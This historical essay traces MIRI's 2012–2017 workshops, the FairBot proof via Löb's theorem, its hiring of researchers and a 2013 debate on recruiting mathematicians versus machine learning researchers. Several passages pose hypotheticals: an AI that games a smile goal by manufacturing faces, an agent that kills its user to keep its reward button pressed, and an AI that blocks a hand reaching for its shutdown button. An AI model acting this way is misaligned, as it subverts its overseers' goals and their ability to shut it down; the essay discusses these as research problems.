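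Writing up the results took much longer than the workshops did. The November 2012 result did not appear in draft until March 2013. In December 2013 MIRI tried having people write up results during the workshop and in the days just after it, "in quick and somewhat dirty form", as Fallenstein put it in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013). This produced seven short reports by 31 December.

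One of them was Hahn (2013), *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. Suppose a reasoner learns that a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100. It should then assign a 90% probability to the property holding for an arbitrary number in that range. Abram Demski's method, the best earlier one, gave about 50% for some numbers. It built a theory by drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that was consistent with those already accepted. Sentences with short descriptions tended to be drawn early, when either answer was still consistent with the 90% figure, so the method was about equally likely to accept either one.

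In the discussion under Fallenstein's post, a reader argued that the report had applied the new information wrongly, and worked through a small case in which the problem disappeared. The report's author conceded that it might well contain something "fishy", "given how rushed I was writing it", then offered another small case meant to bring the problem back. Quick publication had made the draft prone to errors, but it had also brought the problem to people who could work on it.

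The reports were also useful to MIRI for hiring. Fallenstein wrote three of the seven and Nate Soares wrote one, and within three months MIRI announced that it was hiring both.

### What the mathematics demanded

FairBot, a program discussed at the April 2013 workshop, gives a fair idea of what participants needed to know. It plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are two programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. Game theorists had already described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program that does the same thing in slightly different code. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its choice, but when two such programs meet, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

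*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. Its program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

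It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and at first sight mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, which stood in the way of a program trusting its successor, decides the matter here. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, let φ be any sentence, and write □φ for the sentence "there is a proof of φ in S". In symbols, the theorem is:

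if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if S proves L, then φ". Suppose S proves L. Then S also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves φ. By the assumption of the theorem, φ is then true. This argument establishes "if S proves L, then φ", which is L itself, and S can carry out all of it. S therefore proves L, proves that it proves L, and so proves φ.

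Suppose two FairBots, perhaps written by different people, face each other. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and S Peano arithmetic.

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B, and FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A. Both facts follow from the source code, so S proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Putting these together, S proves (□A and □B) → (A and B).
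3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so S proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From lines 2 and 3, S proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of φ. So S proves "A and B".

The proofs the two programs search for therefore exist, and both programs cooperate. By the same argument, two programs would both defect if each cooperated by default and defected only on finding a proof that the other would defect.

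A real program can't search for proofs forever, but Barasz and colleagues noted that a FairBot that checks every proof up to some length will still cooperate with another such FairBot, provided the limit is high enough. Two FairBots can cooperate even if their axioms differ somewhat. The main weakness the researchers saw is that FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could gain more by defecting. Their improved version, PrudentBot, requires a second proof, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against the program that always cooperates. For the second proof it needs a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom it could not rule out a proof that the constant defector cooperates, so it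 could not prove that FairBot would defect against that program.

The authors failed to find a program that was best in any useful general sense, and they described several obstacles to defining one. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses two later papers on games between programs, one of which he wrote with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer.

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) dates its origins to December 2011, when Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posted a related model that he had worked out with Vladimir Nesov. Slepnev was also the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate, in a draft he never published. Patrick LaVictoire, announcing the paper on LessWrong, traced it to ideas about decision theory that had appeared on the forum. He had developed the approach before the April workshop, where others improved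 it. Of the paper's six authors, MIRI already employed Yudkowsky, went on to hire Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Herreshoff, and later offered Bárász a job. Christiano did not join the staff, and neither did Slepnev, who came to the September workshop.

The derivation takes five lines for a reader who knows Löb's theorem. It was harder to think of a program that acts on proofs, and to notice that Löb's theorem, which is about the limits of formal systems, would make it cooperate. Few mathematicians learn provability logic, the branch of logic that covers such arguments, but a determined beginner can learn it from a textbook, as Soares did.

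### The reading list and the first two hires

MIRI had published a list of what to study, *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013). Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, compiled it with some of MIRI's interns and posted it on LessWrong. It covers 22 subjects and includes textbooks, courses at four leading universities, and online courses for people who could not attend those universities. About half of the subjects are mathematics in a strict sense, such as set theory, logic, model theory, incompleteness, category theory, probability and linear algebra. The rest include functional programming, algorithms, quantum computing, machine learning and the psychology of biased judgement.

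The list ends with HPMOR, the Sequences, *Global Catastrophic Risks* and *Good and Real*, a book on decision theory and related paradoxes by Gary Drescher, who attended the September workshop. Helm recommended HPMOR as light reading that "predictably inspires people" to see Friendly AI as important and to do something about it. A student who read the whole list would therefore have learned MIRI's reasons for the research as well as the mathematics.

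Helm told readers that people who knew most of the material rarely got in touch, and that MIRI wanted to talk to any who did. MIRI said in the comments that it was looking for great mathematicians at this stage and did not yet need great programmers. A reader who already knew much of the purer mathematics asked about internships, and MIRI invited an email. Another complained that the list left out game theory and voting theory, which an AI would need to deal with other agents or combine people's preferences.

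By the end of 2013, about a dozen people had contacted MIRI about the version of the list on its website. That page had more visitors that year than the donations page. MIRI could name one person who had come to a workshop through it.

Soares told his story in *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014). He was born in 1989, had bachelor's degrees in computer science and economics, and worked as a programmer at Google in Seattle. He had taken two mathematics courses outside the computer science department, multivariable calculus and real analysis. He had won some regional mathematics competitions at school, but wrote that "nothing much came" of them. He had taught himself the programming language Haskell and dabbled in type theory and category theory, both of which are close to logic.

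Soares read the Sequences around the beginning of 2013. That summer he began donating to MIRI and studying from its list. Between 11 August and 12 December he worked on seven textbooks and finished five, in just under 500 hours. He read the first half of *The Logic of Provability*, one of the two he left unfinished. Most weeks he studied 30 to 40 hours on top of his job, before work, at lunch, in the evenings, and for 8 to 12 hours on each weekend day. When he couldn't solve an exercise, he put it aside, then restated the problem in his own words, and if that failed he asked on a public mathematics forum. His work at Google slipped from "exemplary" to "good", he lost a little weight, and he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep.

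Soares did much of this in public, posting reviews of the textbooks on LessWrong and summaries of two of MIRI's papers. His *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains the result of the first workshop to a reader much like himself who has not seen the paper. He acknowledged that he had successfully signalled his competence and drive "to the right people", and that this had played a part. Before it met him, MIRI could see how fast he learned and how well he explained things.

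MIRI invited him to the first two days of the December workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. He stayed and helped Fallenstein find a result on the trust problem that the participants named "Fallenstein's monster". MIRI made him a research associate in early January, and he became a full-time employee on 1 April 2014.

Five hundred hours is about a third of what European universities count as a full year of study. It was enough partly because Soares already thought like a computer scientist and had unusual stamina, and partly because the field was so young that a newcomer could reach the open problems after reading only a few papers. Soares said he was still a long way behind the others who worked with MIRI. One can't tell from his case how many people tried the same thing and gave up.

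Fallenstein's route was longer. By March 2013, before attending any workshop, Fallenstein had published an approach to the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky recommended to readers for its description of the problem. Fallenstein was then at the University of Vienna and later at Bristol. MIRI could watch Fallenstein work at four workshops, in April, July, November and December, and in that time Fallenstein contributed to the FairBot paper and to several results on the Löbian obstacle.

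MIRI (2014) announced both hires on 13 March. At a party for supporters, Muehlhauser (2014) invited long-standing followers to mark the date on their timelines as when MIRI "starts building its Friendly AI team". Twenty-one months earlier, he had thought members of such a team would probably need to be at the level of IMO medallists. To explain the choice, he cited both hires' work at the workshops and Soares's progress through the course list.

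### Who joined and who did not

MIRI eventually employed seven of the 34 people other than Yudkowsky who attended the seven workshops. LaVictoire joined after Fallenstein and Soares, in March 2015, and Jessica Taylor joined that August. Andrew Critch was on the research staff by 2016 and Demski by 2017. Herreshoff, who had attended the first workshop, left Google for MIRI more than four years later, as MIRI (2017) announced.

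Of the seven people MIRI later hired, five were among the eleven guests at the April 2013 workshop, held before the application form existed, and two were among the 23 people who first came after that workshop. The April group included Herreshoff, who had worked with Yudkowsky for years, and Critch, a founder of CFAR. Workshops worked well for testing people MIRI had already noticed but much less well for finding strangers, although the form did bring in about a dozen.

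Guests who attended more workshops were also more likely to be hired. Seven guests came to three or more workshops, and MIRI hired three of them and made an offer to a fourth. Of the 27 who came once or twice, it hired four. MIRI invited back the people it found most useful, and they returned only if they liked the work, so the difference doesn't show that more workshops would have produced more employees.

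All nine participants in the May 2014 workshop had attended earlier ones, which Muehlhauser said would save the time spent bringing newcomers up to date. MIRI held no other workshops that year because it wanted its researchers to write up existing results and spend more effort on recruitment. Instead, it invited people to Berkeley one or a few at a time, for days or weeks. It named eight such visitors in 2014 and later hired Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen from among them. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen had not attended any of the first seven workshops.

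None of the better-known academics joined MIRI, though several took its problems seriously and gave up their own time to work on them. Nine of the thirteen people at the December workshop came from universities, including the mathematical physicist John Baez of the University of California, Riverside, Cameron Freer of MIT and Will Sawin of Princeton. Baez had already blogged about the first workshop's result, and he wrote two posts about the December meeting, one of which Fallenstein recommended as an introduction to its main themes. Freer attended in September and December, and came back for two workshops on machine learning in 2016. Sawin came twice in 2013. Weaver returned for a longer visit in 2014.

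Workshop participants only had to spend a week in Berkeley, while taking a job at MIRI would have meant leaving a university for a charity with one researcher. MIRI's strategy for 2013 did not require academics to make that move, since they could work on the problems from their universities. Muehlhauser hoped that participants would continue the work at home, but was disappointed that the workshops led to less independent work than he had expected.

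Few of the participants were established researchers. Of the 35 people who attended in 2013, 15 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three were assistant professors or above. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser considered this a weakness of the workshops, because older researchers would have known more of the related results and been better at writing papers that journals would accept.

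He also said that the leading researchers he wanted to work with complained most often that MIRI's problems were too informal, or so poorly described that understanding them would take more effort than they were willing to make. His example was a recorded conversation with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, who had attended the April workshop and, later in 2013, argued with MIRI about which researchers it should try to reach.

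## The 2013 argument over mathematicians and machine learning researchers

On 27 October 2013 Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in computer science, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about MIRI's strategy. He was joined by Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of GiveWell. Karnofsky had called the meeting. He said he often talked with Steinhardt and Amodei about how bad MIRI's strategy was, but didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

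In January 2014 MIRI published a 62-page edited transcript and a short summary of the disagreements. The transcript is a better guide than the summary to who conceded points. Steinhardt drafted the summary, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views poorly and wrote his own versions. Steinhardt kept both versions in the summary.

Everyone agreed that MIRI needed more researchers. Karnofsky said it could either interest mathematicians in its problems or try to recruit academics in machine learning, Steinhardt's field.

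### Proof or statistics

The choice between mathematicians and machine learning researchers depended partly on what the work would involve. Yudkowsky thought that the part of an AI that rewrites its own code would need something close to proof, because any rewrite could permanently change the system's goals. Steinhardt thought that such a complicated system needed statistical guarantees instead.

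Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people smile. At first it can only do this by making them happy, and it succeeds 10,000 times in a row. Then it becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, and does that instead. The earlier tests were accurate, but they covered a situation that no longer exists. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They argued that an AI would need a detailed understanding of people to work out what makes them happy, and thought it strange that anyone would give such a system so crude a goal. Steinhardt added that circumstances change all the time, so a system that broke whenever they did would never get very far.

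On Yudkowsky's view, MIRI would need people who could prove things about reasoning, while on Steinhardt's it would need people who knew how learning systems behave and fail. When Yudkowsky said that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer networks were less mysterious than the ones he had in mind. Steinhardt was right about where the field was going, and the exchange suggests that MIRI could have used more colleagues who worked in machine learning.

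Yudkowsky did better on transparency. He expected engineers to get systems working first and try to understand them afterwards, while Karnofsky hoped for AI tools whose reasoning people could inspect. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had changed his views on AI risk, and gave his reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. One reason was that the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had made transparency look much harder to achieve than he had supposed.

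### Who were the ablest people?

Muehlhauser's main argument about recruitment was that technical problems attracted "higher-g thinkers" (people of higher general intelligence) more easily than strategy research did. He wanted the smartest people in the world to work on the mathematics and then think about strategy too. He was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI risk, and some workshop participants had agreed to join.

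Steinhardt thought this was too simple. He said people have different skills, and he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best ones for the job. Neither man offered evidence. MIRI could have collected some by inviting similar numbers of mathematicians and machine learning researchers to its workshops, giving them the same problems and asking outsiders to judge the results. That would have tested their mathematical work, but not their skill at strategy.

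Yudkowsky later became more doubtful about buying talent. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that nobody could pay "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each and expect great work on AI safety. He argued that these people had succeeded in fields where it is quickly obvious whether a result is good, and might do worse where it is not. He conceded that very talented people had better odds than a random person, especially if they were in their twenties, interested and well read on the subject. Muehlhauser had been looking for much the same kind of people in 2012.

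### Do academics attack their own ideas?

Karnofsky immediately conceded to MIRI that even brilliant academics choose their problems somewhat randomly, and that few ask which problem matters most. He called the willingness to ask this "cause neutrality". Yudkowsky said it was only one of about six rare qualities the work required. He added that he could not say exactly what the others were, and that if he could, he would have written exercises to teach them.

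When pressed, Yudkowsky named self-criticism. He said that people who design a code or a security system then attack it, but people who proposed designs for Friendly AI almost never did. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky thought that such an agent would kill its user to keep its reward button pressed, and that people who studied the model failed to notice this. He had rejected about ten theories of Friendly AI before he published one, which was also bad. He also said that many scientists stopped applying their ordinary standards when they turned to this subject.

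Steinhardt replied that his adviser regularly shouted at him for not criticising his own ideas enough, so at least one academic had the skill. Karnofsky pointed out that a field can be self-critical even when its members are not, and Yudkowsky agreed that academics have an incentive to criticise one another's theories. Karnofsky also thought that people say foolish things about any subject they have considered only casually, and that the standard rises once a subject becomes respectable. Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's argument was circular because all his evidence came from Friendly AI, a field whose importance and proper methods were part of the dispute. He asked for an example from another field in which Yudkowsky had this skill and others lacked it, but did not get one.

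During the conversation, Yudkowsky revised his account. He said he had assumed from the start that the problem was extremely hard and that his first ideas were bound to be wrong, rather than having been especially self-critical. This helped his critics' case more than his own, because a rare habit of mind is difficult to teach, but anyone can warn a newcomer that a problem is harder than it looks.

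Karnofsky said that neither his explanation nor Yudkowsky's could be tested. That seems too pessimistic. MIRI could have paid a few machine learning researchers to work on Friendly AI for several months and seen whether they began to find the flaws in their own proposals. Steinhardt suggested judging such researchers by their general skills and ignoring the quality of their specific proposals for at least the first 100 hours. He compared judging them by those early proposals to judging Yudkowsky by how well he could program a machine learning algorithm, which Yudkowsky had never spent time learning to do.

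MIRI came close to following this advice with Soares, whose months of public study had shown how quickly he learned. But he was already one of Yudkowsky's readers, so his case is weak evidence of how a machine learning researcher without that interest would have done.

### Was MIRI testing for agreement?

Steinhardt also made a more serious charge, that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people's ability in Friendly AI by how far they agreed with things he considered "completely obvious and settled". Yudkowsky said he could see why it looked that way from outside, but it did not look that way to him. Steinhardt asked whether Yudkowsky was denying that he thought these things settled or that he used them to judge people. Yudkowsky did not say which, and repeated that people invented theories and failed to ask how they could go wrong.

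He had a better answer in Fallenstein, who had been working on MIRI's problems for many weeks and who he thought might well be developing the skills he had in mind. He would believe that other people had those skills when he saw them. Less than five months later, MIRI announced that it was hiring Fallenstein, so he was evidently willing to recognise ability in someone else. But this doesn't fully answer the charge, because he still decided whether a new theory looked "completely bogus".

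Christiano is a more useful case because Yudkowsky could admire his work while disagreeing with him on an important question. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had asked the wrong question about how an AI could work out what people would want after long reflection. Yet he called Christiano's idea about probability and truth, the basis of the November 2012 result, "extremely representative" of what might get round the Löbian obstacle. It would have been harder for him to admire work by someone who thought the obstacle irrelevant, as many machine learning researchers presumably did. MIRI could have settled whether Yudkowsky's ratings followed quality or agreement by having him and some outside experts rate the same proposals without knowing who had written them, then comparing the results.

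The argument came up again nine years later. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He wrote in it that reading and agreeing with the list could not make someone a core researcher. A core researcher had to be able to write it from scratch without prompting, and as far as he could tell nobody else had done so. Christiano disagreed in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He said that which ideas counted as important mostly reflected Yudkowsky's own intellectual focus, and that other people had made more careful arguments about more important difficulties. He cited a report by his own organisation that included at least ten difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's, about half of which were also on Yudkowsky's list.

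This is close to Steinhardt's complaint, and it came from someone who had worked on MIRI's problems for years. Yudkowsky's 2022 standard was also harder for an outsider to meet than the one he had applied to Fallenstein, who had started from a problem MIRI supplied.

### How finished must a problem be?

MIRI could reach academics only if it had problems to offer them. Yudkowsky believed that he had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before anyone else could take it on, because most of the work was in stating it exactly. This was why MIRI had put so much effort into the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky valued it because it was "crisp and mathy", which meant that other people could work on it. He did not think it was a major barrier to building AI, and said that it might never arise in a real system.

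Steinhardt was surprised. He had heard Yudkowsky say several times that the obstacle was not big, and had taken him to mean that it was real but minor. He had only skimmed MIRI's main paper on the subject. If someone who had spent part of a workshop with MIRI could misunderstand why it had chosen its best-known problem, other academics were likely to do the same.

Amodei thought that MIRI should instead explain in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, and that capable people would then work out the rest. MIRI's summary attributes this view to Steinhardt too, but in Open Philanthropy's transcript he concedes that Yudkowsky's method would attract more people. He said that many academics would take on a problem that was already 80% solved because it offered them an easy paper.

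They then had a chance to try Amodei's method on Steinhardt. Yudkowsky described in words the open problem of designing an AI that can rewrite itself but keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt suspected that known techniques could solve it. He proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps or so and stops if it reads a one.

Yudkowsky said that this overlooked the AI's incentives. It will achieve less of its goals if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to build a new machine without the button. Steinhardt then suggested an AI that pursues its goals as well as it can but must always stop when the signal comes. Yudkowsky asked what it would do if it saw a hand moving towards the button, and Steinhardt agreed that it would block the hand. Steinhardt now understood the problem, but thought it was too early to work on it, because researchers first had to work out how an AI should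 reason about a world that includes itself.

Steinhardt had produced formal versions of the problem within minutes, as Amodei predicted, but the problem he formalized was an easier one, as Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky needed several corrections to explain the intended problem, which is easier to do in a conversation than in a paper. A fairer test would have been to publish some problems in plain English and others half solved, then count the people who worked on each.

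### The second conversation

Muehlhauser and Steinhardt met again on 21 January 2014, and MIRI published a six-page record of their talk. Muehlhauser had noticed that AI researchers who dismissed MIRI's concerns had seldom studied them. A researcher might tell him that human-level AI was 300 years away, then admit to never having looked at any arguments about it. Steinhardt thought researchers who knew how fast their field moved could reasonably trust their own judgement. He said their daily research did not depend on when human-level AI would arrive, because they worked on whatever difficulty came next.

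He therefore advised MIRI to show academics a "next core difficulty" instead of arguing that a whole area was important. MIRI could start from errors in the automated systems that people increasingly relied on, without having to persuade anyone about superintelligence. His favourite problem was how to turn what people want from a program into an exact specification. Researchers who verify programs were already good at proving that a program met a specification, but writing one that captured what people meant was much harder, and few were trying to do it.

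Muehlhauser was sympathetic and had already drafted an article along these lines. He thought program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification, might be even more useful than MIRI's work on decision theory. Steinhardt agreed, and said he did not know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant "because I don't think it's likely to be relevant".

Muehlhauser thought the most useful researchers were those motivated by Friendly AI. A broader appeal might bring in more researchers without giving them that motive, and he doubted it would lead them to work on what Yudkowsky considered useful. Steinhardt replied that the relevance of program synthesis to safety was easier to see, so MIRI would have less persuading to do.

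They also discussed the writing that had brought MIRI most of its supporters. According to MIRI's record, Steinhardt said that Yudkowsky's posts were good at persuading people of a particular view and had drawn many readers to LessWrong. But he said that sceptical, capable researchers did not necessarily want to be persuaded, and he thought Muehlhauser's plainer style would suit them better. Yudkowsky's posts were therefore likely to attract people who enjoyed his way of arguing and to put off some of the academics MIRI was now trying to reach.

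### What happened when academics took an interest

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* later in 2014. Karnofsky had expected machine learning researchers to ignore or dismiss it, because he thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, though stated more clearly and carefully. In 2012 he had assumed that experts had strong arguments against MIRI but were not bothering to make them. The book's reception, and a conference on AI risk soon afterwards, persuaded him that they had no such arguments and that many had just never thought about the issue.

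By 2016 he believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. This supported what Muehlhauser had told Steinhardt about AI researchers. But the book had also raised the subject's standing among people who worked on AI, as Karnofsky had urged MIRI to do in 2013.

Steinhardt and Amodei followed their own advice when they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Christiano and others. It surveyed about 170 papers and picked out problems for machine learning researchers to work on. Raji and Dobbe, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), call it a "commonly cited taxonomy". They quote its definition of an accident, in which a designer has one aim in mind but the finished system produces harmful and unexpected results. Yudkowsky's AI that manufactures smiling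 faces, which Steinhardt and Amodei had found implausible, fits that definition well. Steinhardt later helped write another list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of research in the field, cites both lists.

Academics had proved willing to work on safety problems that came from their own field, but Yudkowsky did not think this had helped much. In *AGI Ruin* he complained that nearly everyone in AI safety chose problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper. Christiano rejected much of the rest of Yudkowsky's case, but he also thought that researchers drifted towards whatever was easiest to work on and that few were working effectively on the most important problems.

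## The summer fellows program and the larger team, 2015 to 2017

At the start of 2015 MIRI's research team was Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares. Interest in AI risk was growing after Bostrom's book, and in January leading AI researchers discussed the subject at a Puerto Rico conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded the year before. That summer MIRI's donors gave $632,000 in its largest fundraiser so far. Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, recalled in a review of the year that MIRI had planned to expand to a core team of about ten. It looked for the new people partly through a summer school it set up with CFAR.

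### Three weeks in July

The first MIRI Summer Fellows Program ran from 7 to 26 July 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. MIRI paid for it and CFAR ran it. CFAR announced it only at the end of April, when many people had already made summer plans, and would go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants. Applicants signed up for an admissions interview. Those invited paid nothing, and some could get help with travel costs. The organisers wanted mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal requirements. They thought they could not have run such a programme a year earlier, because many mathematically able people had only recently begun to take AI risk seriously.

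The aim was to improve participants' abilities in four areas. CFAR and MIRI's *AI Summer Fellows Program*, the announcement for 2018, describes them in full:

1. the reasoning techniques that CFAR taught at its introductory and advanced workshops;
2. clear thinking about philosophically confusing questions, as taught in the Sequences;
3. forecasting the development of AI and the effects of attempts to make it safer, as in *Superintelligence*;
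4. technical research, with crash courses in decision theory, in how an agent can reason about itself, and in assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

Only the last of these was mathematics. A long-standing LessWrong reader might have picked up the rest over several years, so the programme could give a mathematician from outside the community much of the same background in three weeks. Muehlhauser had similarly proposed in 2012 to find people with mathematical ability first and teach them rationality afterwards.

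MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) credits the 2015 programme with one full-time and two part-time researchers, but does not give the number of participants. MIRI had said beforehand that the 2016 programme would be smaller, and 14 people attended it, so at least 15 probably came in 2015. If so, MIRI took on at most one participant in five, and at most one in fifteen full-time. The research workshops of 2012 to 2014 had a similar rate, with seven of 34 guests later becoming employees, but some took years to join.

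Scott Garrabrant was the full-time researcher. One of the part-time researchers was probably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a Berkeley graduate student in logic who attended the programme and became a research associate. The other could have been one of MIRI's other associates or interns. Another participant, Eric Bruylant, joined Arbital, an online discussion platform that grew out of an idea of Yudkowsky's.

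MIRI already knew Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen, who had both visited in 2014, but the programme helped them make up their minds, according to CFAR's (2017) case studies of former participants. Garrabrant had a year left of his doctorate and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral post in combinatorics. After the programme he committed to MIRI and finished the doctorate in five months. He guessed that without the programme he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the other post. Benson-Tilsen had assumed that he needed several more years of education before he could contribute, and the programme persuaded him to start at once.

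Soares called the programme a resounding success. One participant disagreed, doubting that anyone had gained new skills. The participant thought people had learned new ideas, come to accept certain views and made friends, which was more than enough to explain the hires. Soares replied that he had never meant that the typical participant improved. He would normally have expected such a programme only to nudge a few people towards the field, so he considered it a great success to get even one very talented researcher who would not otherwise have joined. The programme did well by that standard, but the participant's explanation fits Garrabrant's account better than the idea that CFAR trained him to do research.

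MIRI gained a lot from Garrabrant. By early 2016 its researchers had divided the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved statements into two parts. The first was to respect known relations between statements. If a reasoner knows that a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, its probabilities for those two outputs should add up to at most one, even if it has no time to run the computation. The second was to learn from patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, a reasoner should expect 3 and 8 to appear equally often, even without a proof.

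MIRI had an algorithm for each part, but the two seemed incompatible. While walking to work, Garrabrant thought of a way to combine them, and the result was logical induction. A reasoner that uses it believes, roughly, that anything its future self is confident of is probably true. This is a weaker version of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a system that relies on proof.

Soares considered logical induction MIRI's most important result in five years. Opinions outside MIRI were mixed, as MIRI (2016) acknowledged when it answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that October. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it important, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it.

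### The 2016 programme and its successors

The second program lasted 16 days in June and July 2016. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) described it as both a crash course on MIRI's research and a retreat where staff and potential collaborators could get to know one another. The 14 attendees included undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors.

The fellows began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a day of rest. They then took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and spent three days on joint research, modelled on the earlier workshops. After another day off, they spent three days practising forecasting, talking individually with MIRI's researchers, planning future work and discussing "security mindset", the habit of attacking one's own designs, which Yudkowsky had found very rare in 2013.

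Participants spent more time at the CFAR retreat than on research. MIRI had two weeks to see whether it got on with them, but only three days to watch them work on its problems, about half as long as at a research workshop. MIRI said that finding employees was not the main purpose. The recap appeared too soon after the second programme to show whether it had produced any employees.

The 2018 programme ran from 27 June to 14 July and had places for a little over 20 people. A member of MIRI's staff interviewed the finalists. The 2019 programme ran from 9 to 24 August at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. CFAR and MIRI (2019) described it as the fifth annual programme, so there must also have been one in 2017.

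By then the four aims had changed, and the list in CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) no longer mentions decision theory or logical uncertainty. Participants would learn what leading researchers disagreed about and how to evaluate their proposals for making AI safe. They would also practise "deconfusion", which included noticing gaps in an argument that had seemed complete. This prepared participants better for a field with many competing approaches, but a mathematician would have learned less from the description about the problems MIRI had spent years trying to state precisely.

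### The researchers announced in August 2015

On the last day of the 2015 fundraiser, MIRI (2015) introduced five recent or future members of its research team. Only Garrabrant had come through the summer program. The other four had all attended a research workshop by April 2013.

Patrick LaVictoire had joined in March. He already knew people around MIRI when he went to a CFAR workshop in 2012, while he was choosing between an academic career and data science. The workshop helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley. It also brought him closer to MIRI's circle, which led him to attend the research workshops, co-write the FairBot paper and eventually take the job. He guessed that CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%.

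Jessica Taylor started on 1 August. She belonged to the Bay Area's rationalist community and had worked with MIRI in her spare time for many months, but had been planning to do machine learning research at Google. She spent much of a CFAR workshop in January 2015 thinking about her career, and decided on MIRI instead. She thought she would probably have joined eventually without the workshop, but saw a 10% to 50% chance that she never would have. At MIRI she led a second research agenda, on machine learning, which Soares guessed would probably not have existed without her.

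Andrew Critch, a former trader at Jane Street Capital, started on 1 September. As a founder of CFAR and SPARC, he had helped create the channels MIRI used to find other people.

Mihály Bárász, the lead author of the FairBot paper, had a perfect score at the IMO. MIRI (2015) credited the fundraiser and that summer's workshops for its offers to him and Garrabrant. Bárász was due to start in the autumn, but by December he had postponed until 2016. In October 2016 MIRI still described him as a future colleague. He seems never to have started, since CFAR counted six research fellows at MIRI in January 2017, the same number as at the end of 2015 without him.

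The 2015 expansion relied mostly on people MIRI had met two or more years earlier. Personal contacts had also mattered for the two 2014 hires. MIRI had discussed a full-time job with Fallenstein, who felt unable to leave a doctorate until a conversation with a CFAR staff member in the summer of 2013 helped identify what was wrong with the idea and how to fix it. Soares had studied publicly for months, but he said that MIRI took him on because Fallenstein asked after him, and that otherwise he would have needed at least a couple more years to get involved.

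Soares believed that if any of these researchers had not joined between 2013 and 2016, MIRI would probably not have found someone else. But a mathematician who had watched the 2015 programme closely thought it had produced several other people worth hiring, if MIRI had had the money and staff to take them on. Both may be right, since MIRI had only a handful of researchers and little time to supervise newcomers. It slowed its growth in the first half of 2016 to settle in the people it already had.

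### Reading groups, a forum and internships

People who lived far from Berkeley could study MIRI's research problems in MIRIx groups, which met locally with MIRI's support. MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. For one at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Sam Eisenstat invited members of the local LessWrong mailing list to lunch and an afternoon of mathematics.

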